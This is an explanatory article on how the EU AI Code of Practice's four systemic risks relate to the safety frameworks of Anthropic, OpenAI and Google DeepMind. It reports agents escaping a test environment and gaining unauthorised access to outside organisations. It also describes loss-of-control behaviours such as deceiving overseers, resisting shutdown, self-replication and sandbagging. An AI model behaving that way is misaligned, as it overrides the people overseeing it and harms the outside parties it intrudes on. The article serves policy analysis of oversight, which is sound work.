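# The EU Code of Practice's four systemic risks and the risk categories of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

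## The Code of Practice and the developers' safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments meant to help developers of large AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; loss of control, meaning humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

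Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had drawn up their own risk lists before the Code existed. Each list is part of a safety framework, a policy in which the developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for and what safeguards follow from the results. The companies' lists partly overlap with the Code's and have a different legal standing.

### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety,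 security, fundamental rights or society.

Providers of such models have four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces in full. They must evaluate their models, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies), and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Article 55 does not list the risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties, and the Code exists largely to fill that gap.

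Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

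### What signing the Code does

Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its obligations under the article until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

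Under Article 55, only harmonised standards give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Commentators sometimes overstate the benefit of signing, as CSET did when it described a "presumption of conformity", with regulators assuming that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other methods.

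Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, were among the first signatories. The European Commission's list names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Some may not have signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is optional for companies that neither build nor plan to build models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI signed only that chapter, a decision it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

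Meta refused the whole Code. Kroet (2025) reported that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta places on the EU market, but Meta has not committed to the Code's list of four systemic risks and can propose another way to identify and assess systemic risks.

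### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish breaches until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) put at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission described these as reserve powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), saying that the AI Office would continue its technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers where those discussions fell short.

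The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in August, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, covering the security of their models, their use of independent external evaluators and their monitoring of models after release.

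On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about specific incidents. That summer, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

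How far the Act covers a company's testing is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers consider testing exempt. The Act's text offers some support for this view, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code's signatories have committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code may therefore be clearer than the Act on this point for signatories, but any fine would have to be based on the Act.

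Another weakness is that regulators depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results.

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks grew out of company policy, with no statute behind them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Three had detailed policies in place by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared them that August. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The three policies, as they stood then, were these:

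- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out a ladder of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on American biosafety levels, with stricter precautions on each rung.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded each risk from low to critical, and a model could go on release only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used Critical Capability Levels, each marking the minimum that a model would have to be able to do in order to cause a particular severe harm.

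All three companies have since revised these documents, but every version uses the same basic mechanism. The developer picks a category of risk and writes a threat model, which describes who could do what with the AI model and how harm would follow. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a description of the level of ability at which the existing precautions would no longer be enough. It then runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached the threshold, and if so it adds safeguards before going further.

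A hypothetical example shows how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a developer adopts the category "financial-market disruption". In its threat model, a small criminal group bets that a large company's share price will fall, then uses an AI model to push the price down by placing coordinated orders from several thousand trading accounts. This scheme currently requires skilled traders and programmers, who must also keep the exchange's surveillance software from detecting the orders. The danger is that the model would supply these scarce skills to people who lack them, so the developer sets its threshold at a model that can plan and carry out the whole scheme without expert help and without being detected.

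To test for this, the developer builds a simulated exchange with realistic surveillance software and gives the model trading tools and plenty of computing time. It tests a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Before testing, the developer sets the threshold at 20 successes in 100 attempts, with a warning line at 10 in case the test understates the model's ability. This year's model succeeds 3 times and goes on sale with ordinary precautions. Next year's model succeeds 24 times, which is above the threshold.

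That result triggers the safeguards. The developer adds a filter that blocks requests for manipulative trading, and it checks the identity of customers who connect the model to brokerage accounts. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. Outside testers then try to get past the filter. If they succeed, the developer delays the release until it has fixed the filter.

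Much of this depends on judgement. Another developer could have chosen 40 successes, or a threat model with a foreign government instead of a criminal gang, and reached a different conclusion about the same model. The choice of category matters most because every later step depends on it. Without the category "financial-market disruption", the developer would have had no reason to build the simulated exchange, and next year's model would have gone on sale with ordinary precautions.

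### A duty to assess and a choice of category

A signatory of the Code follows nearly the same steps under other names. It identifies a systemic risk, writes "systemic risk scenarios" instead of threat models, defines "systemic risk tiers" instead of capability thresholds, evaluates the model against those tiers, and adds mitigations where needed. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The important difference is in the first step, where signatories identify risks by two routes under Measure 2.1.

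Signatories identify systemic risks by two routes. In the first, an open search, the signatory lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights and the like, studies them, and decides which are systemic. The invented developer would have to consider market disruption here if there were signs that its model could cause it, but it could stop there if it concluded, with reasons, that the risk was not systemic. In the second, the signatory must take up the four risks that Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists as specified systemic risks, whatever its own search finds. It must also define measurable tiers for each of the four, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use a different kind of test if tiers are not suitable.

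As CSET pointed out, the Code lets providers set their own acceptable level of risk. CSET argued that having to set it in advance keeps them from adjusting it just before a release, but that is only partly true. Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its framework, including its risk tiers, as long as it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A signatory cannot drop any of the four risks from its assessment and still claim to follow the Code.

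A category in a company's own framework has no comparable protection. METR found in 2024 that all three policies included provisions for revising them as the developers learned more. If the invented developer decided next year that exchanges were well enough defended, it could delete "financial-market disruption" and stop running the test. Neither the Code nor Article 55 would require it to keep that category in its policy. The developer might have a good reason for the change, such as finding that the threat model was unrealistic.

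"Covered" can therefore mean that the Code requires a company to assess a risk, or that the company's own safety framework has a category for it. If a risk is assessed only because the Code requires it, the framework has no threshold for that risk that would trigger the company's own safeguards. If a risk is in the framework but not among the Code's four, the Code requires an assessment only if the open search identifies the risk as systemic. Outsiders can't always tell which case applies. A signatory may describe its assessment in a separate compliance framework, written to show how it meets its legal duties. The AI Office receives the unredacted text, but the company only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

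## From the first company categories to the Code's list, 2023 to July 2025

### The companies choose their categories

Anthropic published the first of the three safety frameworks in September 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter precautions to the dangers of catastrophic misuse, above all by people seeking CBRN weapons, and of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around two capability thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the research that produces new AI systems. The company promised to study cyber operations but set no threshold for them.

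On 18 December 2023, OpenAI followed with a longer list in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion covered the risk that a model convinces people to change their beliefs or to act on them. It also included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Model autonomy combined several dangers, including self-replication and AI R&D automation. A model would reach the top level, "critical", if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instructions, break out through the company's existing security, or carry out AI research entirely on its own.

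OpenAI said that in choosing these four categories it was looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. Keeping the categories separate meant that a rise in risk in any one would trigger precautions, and that specialists could design tests and safeguards for their own field. OpenAI admitted that it had grouped some risks for operational convenience, that its thresholds were speculative and that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep searching for risks it had missed.

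Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (17 May 2024) had seven Critical Capability Levels in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. Google DeepMind chose these domains after a preliminary analysis of where future models seemed most likely to cause severe harm, and did not include persuasion. It described most of the risks as misuse by people. In machine learning R&D, for example, it was concerned that a model able to triple the pace of algorithmic progress could help malicious actors build powerful systems of their own.

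Google DeepMind left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans of their own accord, for later versions of its framework. It also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risk, for which it already tested its models but had set no thresholds. The second version, from February 2025, addressed both subjects by widening biosecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk and adding deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. It also dropped autonomy as a separate domain.

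By that point all three companies had thresholds for biological weapons and for AI R&D automation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyberattacks, and Anthropic did not. Only OpenAI had one for persuasion.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had done little to narrow these differences. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they mitigated it. Each company could decide for itself which severe risks to include. In August 2024, METR found common elements in all three existing policies, most of them procedural. Each company described thresholds, safeguards and the conditions under which it would halt deployment or development, and had rules on accountability and on how thoroughly and how often to test.

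### Six entries in the first draft, November 2024

The EU began work on the Code with a public consultation, which closed in September 2024 after 427 submissions. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group responsible for identifying and assessing systemic risks. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

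That draft's taxonomy, which the law firm DLA Piper summarised in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, had six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Automated AI research and discrimination later lost their separate entries.

Another law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, shows how the drafters separated AI research from loss of control. Loss of control meant people being unable to control a powerful autonomous model. The AI research entry covered the risk that automation could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredicted results. People could in principle lose track of where the technology was heading even while they controlled every individual model.

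The discrimination entry covered illegal discrimination against individuals and communities, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*. The manipulation entry was broad and included large-scale disinformation and a loss of trust in the media. Discrimination was the only one of the six entries with no counterpart in any of the three companies' frameworks.

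The AI Office then gave participants two weeks after publication to comment through its online form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It asked what criteria should make a risk systemic, which risks should be added to the taxonomy first, and how the taxonomy should treat AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Respondents could write up to 500 characters for each answer about the taxonomy, compared with 2,000 for most answers about transparency and copyright. The AI Office received 354 submissions.

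### Five entries and a set of criteria, December 2024

In December the chairs and vice-chairs responded with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which listed five "selected systemic risks" that signatories would have to include in their risk identification. Automated AI research no longer had a separate entry. It was now part of "loss of human oversight", alongside models that deceive people or evade their supervision. The drafters kept the concern about speed, warning in this entry of capabilities that could "greatly accelerate" AI research.

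The drafters did not explain the merger directly, but they probably made it because they distinguished capabilities from risks. They wrote that they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", and they put automated AI research on a separate list of capabilities that may cause systemic risks. A model can have the ability to do AI research without harming anyone, whereas losing oversight of a model is a harmful outcome.

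The drafters kept discrimination on the list but narrowed it to large-scale illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies, for example when many organisations use the same biased model to make high-stakes decisions about people. They excluded intentional misuse and noted that the entry did not apply to lawful expression or to the arts and sciences.

The second draft also disclosed how the drafters had chosen the entries. Some criteria came from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Others described how the harm behaves: whether it can spread faster than people can respond, set off further harms or be impossible to reverse, and whether a few people can cause a great deal of it. The remaining criteria were practical:

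- Major international documents had to recognise the risk sufficiently. The drafters named four as examples: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD study of future AI risks.
- A company that provides a model had to be able to assess the risk meaningfully, even if only others could reduce it.
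- Existing work by some model providers, scientists or others had to have shown that at least some aspects of the risk could be assessed.

The last of these is the clearest case in the drafting history of the companies' own work counting in favour of listing a risk. Evidence from scientists and other bodies also counted under it, so a risk could qualify without being in any company's framework. The drafters judged that discrimination, which was in none of the frameworks, met the criteria.

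Risks outside the five went on a second list, which signatories would have to consider when looking for further systemic risks. It included major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance, sexual abuse material, and harm to democratic processes, the economy or the environment. The drafters were not certain that any of these lists belonged in the Code. They suggested that parts of the taxonomy might be better placed in guidelines from the AI Office, because systemic risk is a concept in the Act and has to mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the Code.

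### Discrimination leaves the list, March 2025

The Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its list of obligatory risks now had four entries: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination had moved to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration".

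In their opening statement to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said this round streamlined, clarified and added detail after 336 comments on the previous version, but they did not discuss the change to the list. One possible reason for the change is that the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The second draft had described discrimination as a matter of a model's "propensities", while most of the other entries concerned what a powerful model could do.

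Civil society groups objected at once. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. It added that recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples, yet neither was among the selected risks. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations complained that the draft mentioned fundamental rights for information only and did not tell companies where to start investigating. They also argued that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report, one of the documents the drafters had earlier used to justify their selection.

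The critics' point about the wording of recital 110 was sound, but a recital helps readers interpret a law and does not by itself require a code of practice to put every example on a mandatory list. Their stronger complaint was about the word "potential", because if a company could treat the second list as optional, it might not assess discrimination at all.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after the drafters missed the Act's target date of 2 May. The final text partly addressed that complaint. Discrimination did not return to the obligatory list, but in Appendix 1.1 signatories commit to drawing on a set of examples when they compile the risks their model could pose. These include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and the environment. A signatory can still conclude that none of the examples is a systemic risk of its model.

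| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Cyber offence | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Loss of control | Own entry | Own entry, as loss of human oversight | Own entry | Own entry |
| Automated AI research | Own entry | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control, in narrower terms |
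| Manipulation | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Large-scale discrimination | Own entry | Own entry | Off the obligatory list | Off the obligatory list |

### The four entries in Appendix 1.4

The final list takes up less than a page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It appears under the heading "Specified systemic risks" in the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

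The CBRN entry covers risks from enabling "attacks or accidents" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The December draft mentioned only weapons attacks, while the final wording also covers a laboratory that causes an outbreak by mistake while following a model's advice. A model can contribute to an attack by making it much easier for malicious people to get started, or by making the result much more harmful. The second possibility matters because a model that is no help to a beginner might still allow a trained biologist to design something worse than before. The entry covers every stage, from designing and acquiring the weapon or material to releasing and using it.

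Under loss of control, the drafters list several ways people might lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down. A model's goals might not match what people intended, or it might deceive its overseers, resist attempts to change it, seek power, or copy or improve itself. The last item is "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", which is what remains of the separate entry on AI research.

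The surviving phrase covers less than the original entry did. Suppose a company's researchers use AI systems to work five times faster, but still choose every experiment and can shut down every model. The first draft treated that acceleration as a possible systemic risk in itself. On the plain wording of the final entry, it counts only if it leads to people losing control of a model. Appendix 1.3 still lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that a signatory takes into account when identifying risks.

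The drafters limited the cyber offence entry to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including those on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Everyday online fraud is not its main target. Like the CBRN entry, it covers both lower barriers for attackers and greater impact. Its examples follow the course of an attack: finding a weakness in software, writing code that exploits it, using that code in a real operation, and repeating the attack against many targets.

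Harmful manipulation has the most elaborate definition. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The December draft mentioned only large-scale manipulation, whereas under the final text a model that helps someone deceive a single central banker could qualify. The drafters draw particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. They connect the entry to threats to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. That clause preserves a small part of the concern about discrimination, but it would not cover a biased recruitment tool that manipulates nobody.

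Small differences in wording affect how much a signatory has to cover. In every entry except loss of control, the detail follows the words "This includes", and the Code's glossary defines "including" and its variants as introducing a minimum set of items. In the loss of control entry, risks "may emerge from" the listed behaviours, which reads as a set of possible causes, so a company has somewhat more room to decide which of them apply to its model. Where the meaning of the appendix is in doubt, signatories agree to interpret it in good faith, taking into account the likelihood and severity of the harm.

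### What the drafters drew on

The drafters introduced the final list by saying they had compiled it after considering the types of risk in the Act, the nature and sources of systemic risks set out elsewhere in the appendix, and "international approaches" under Article 56(1) and recital 110 of the Act.

Recital 110 has its own list of risks, which it attributes to international approaches. The list includes deliberate misuse, failures to keep models aligned with human intent, CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that control physical systems. It also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, and single events that set off chain reactions. It closely resembles a list in the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments agreed in October 2023.

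Some of the Code's wording also comes from the recital, which describes CBRN risk in terms of lower barriers to entry for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons, and cyber risk in terms of vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use. Appendix 1.4 of the Code uses nearly the same expressions. For these two risks, and for most of loss of control, the drafters could cite a text that EU legislators had already adopted.

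The recital explains the selection less well. As CDT pointed out, it names discrimination and privacy alongside the risks that the drafters kept, so they must have used other criteria to choose among its items. It also refers to disinformation, while the Code's entry on manipulation extends to personalised persuasion and the manipulation of individual decision-makers. The practical criteria in the second draft explain part of the selection, but the final text keeps only the criteria based on the Act and on the nature of the harm, now as guidance for signatories when they look for risks themselves.

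The stated sources of the list do not name any company frameworks. Their influence is easier to see in the drafters' account of their method. The drafters wrote in the opening statement to the third draft that they continued to draw on "industry best practice", along with research on AI governance, international approaches and the experience of providers. They also held workshops with the companies. The second draft would have required each signatory to consider other developers' published frameworks when improving its own.

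In the final chapter this became a general standard of quality. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A signatory has to adopt a state-of-the-art framework. Existing industry practice is therefore a starting point for how well a company must assess a risk, but the definition does not affect which four risks are obligatory.

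METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft of the Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies. The Code and company policies were evidently similar enough by 2025 to combine in one document, although METR noted that nobody had reviewed the sample for legal compliance. This similarity does not establish whether the Code's drafters copied the companies' categories, since both sides also drew on the same research and international documents.

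### What a place on the list requires

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to cover the four listed risks, so the company's own work starts with assessing how serious each one is. Most of that work is the same as for a systemic risk the company identifies itself. A hypothetical example about harmful manipulation shows the steps.

Under Measure 2.2, the company writes scenarios. In one, a political group gives the model personal data on a million voters. The model holds a long conversation with each voter, posing as a neighbour and adapting its arguments to the voter's fears. In another, a lobbyist uses the model to prepare months of misleading correspondence with a single minister. The Code lets the company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided both are appropriate.

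The company next collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as research on how chatbots change opinions, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. This information shapes the tests under Measure 3.2. For example, the company might recruit several thousand volunteers, have some talk to the model and others to trained human canvassers, and measure how much their opinions have changed a month later. It must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

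Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to try to draw out the model's full ability in such tests, at least as well as the people in the scenario could. If a political group could plausibly retrain the model on successful campaign speeches, testing the ordinary public version would not be enough. Testers must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

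Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company may skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty. It may also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the same risk.

The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a precise figure. The company then compares the evidence with the acceptance criteria it set under Measure 4.1, which must include tiers for a listed risk. The lowest tier for manipulation might be a model that persuades as well as an average campaign volunteer, and the next a model that outperforms the best professional campaigners.

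The company also has to leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. Its framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Reaching a tier does not automatically bar a model from the market, since the company can add safeguards and assess the risk again.

The Code requires companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add a model's tendencies. This suits CBRN and cyber offence, where the main question is what a model enables people to do, better than loss of control, which depends heavily on what a model is inclined to do. If two models were equally able to evade supervision but only one ever tried, tiers based on capabilities alone would place both at the same level.

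The company has to write a report for the AI Office before it places the model on the market. The Code requires the report to contain the test results, a justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation against what the model did.

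The exception for similarly safe models can reduce this work considerably. A company can use it for manipulation only if it foresees no scenarios materially different from those for the older model, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. The older model would normally have gone through the full process itself. But the Code also accepts as the reference any model that was on the market before the Code's publication, provided that the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A signatory can therefore rely on a comparison with a model that was never tested for manipulation under the Code.

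## OpenAI removes persuasion from its tracked categories, April 2025

For sixteen months, OpenAI was the only one of the three companies with a threshold for persuasion. It removed persuasion from its tracked categories on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the new version, no level of persuasive ability was enough on its own to delay a release.

### How the 2023 framework graded persuasion

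In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded a model's persuasion by the quality of human persuasion it could match. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes so much work. OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner and a highly polished podcast. OpenAI graded models this way because a model could mass-produce persuasion of any quality up to its own level with almost no effort.

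| Level | The model persuades about as well as | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
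| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain who would count as a country-wide change agent, and it left a wide gap between the medium and high levels. A model that argued better than any professional campaigner would be well past medium but would not clearly reach high.

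The difference between those two grades mattered because OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower. If a model scored critical, OpenAI would also stop developing it until safeguards brought it down to high. OpenAI said that if a newly trained model scored high on persuasion, the company would hold back the release, tighten security so that foreign disinformation groups could not steal the model, and keep testing until satisfied that the safeguards worked. It would also ask outside auditors to confirm the result, if it could find qualified ones.

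The framework included sample tests with invented results. Some measured whether people changed their political opinions after reading an article by the model or after a long series of conversations with a digital "friend". Others measured whether the model could get people to do things such as donate to charity, install a browser extension or type a password into a fake login page. In one, the model tried to persuade OpenAI employees to copy a model's weights to a new location.

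### Medium ratings in 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI reported its ratings in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In August 2024, the *GPT-4o System Card* rated the model's written persuasion as just inside the medium risk level, using thresholds OpenAI had set before the study. Participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

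OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice mode low. In its survey of more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips by people did, and its spoken conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the model's clips and conversations was close to zero. GPT-4o scored low in every other category, so its written persuasion alone raised its overall rating to medium.

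OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) also rated o1 medium, the same as its predecessor o1-preview. The main test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts, then asked human graders to score those replies and real users' replies from 1 to 5. After 3,000 gradings, a random model reply had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a random human reply. OpenAI would have considered anything above 95 percent clearly superhuman. It kept o1 at medium because the model "does not outperform top human writers".

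This test measured how persuasive an argument looked to a third person, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Two other tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, were even less like real persuasion, since o1 had to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money or saying a particular word. The earlier study of GPT-4o was better evidence because it measured people's own opinions.

The ratings may also have been too low. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had mostly tested something other than the finished model. He also thought OpenAI had failed to draw out the model's full ability in many of its Preparedness tests.

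OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, gave the next model, o3-mini, the same medium rating for persuasion. In February, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* still listed persuasion among the risks that the company evaluated. OpenAI also said in the update that it was working on a revised framework with refined thresholds, but did not say that it would remove a category.

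### Five criteria and a definition of severe harm

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company introduced five criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta. A risk must meet all of them for OpenAI to make the capability behind it a Tracked Category, with thresholds, regular tests and safeguards:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
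2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would reach the framework's definition of severe.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with the same kind of perpetrator.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

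Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 threshold for catastrophic risk, which covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm "many individuals". OpenAI tracked persuasion under that earlier threshold, so a higher threshold does little to explain its removal.

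Three capabilities became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI's name for AI R&D automation). Each has two thresholds, high and critical. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had not affected its decisions.

The company also created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. There are five of these:

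- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in tests than in real use, so that the tests are misleading.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers models that survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and sabotaging safety measures.
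- Nuclear and radiological capabilities moved here from the old CBRN category, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study it.

Persuasion is in neither group, although parts of the old category now fall under other categories. Social engineering comes under long-range autonomy, where a model might need it to complete an attack, and deception comes under undermining safeguards. Neither group covers the effect on what people in general believe and do, which is the part of the old category closest to the Code's entry on harmful manipulation.

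### Where OpenAI moved persuasion

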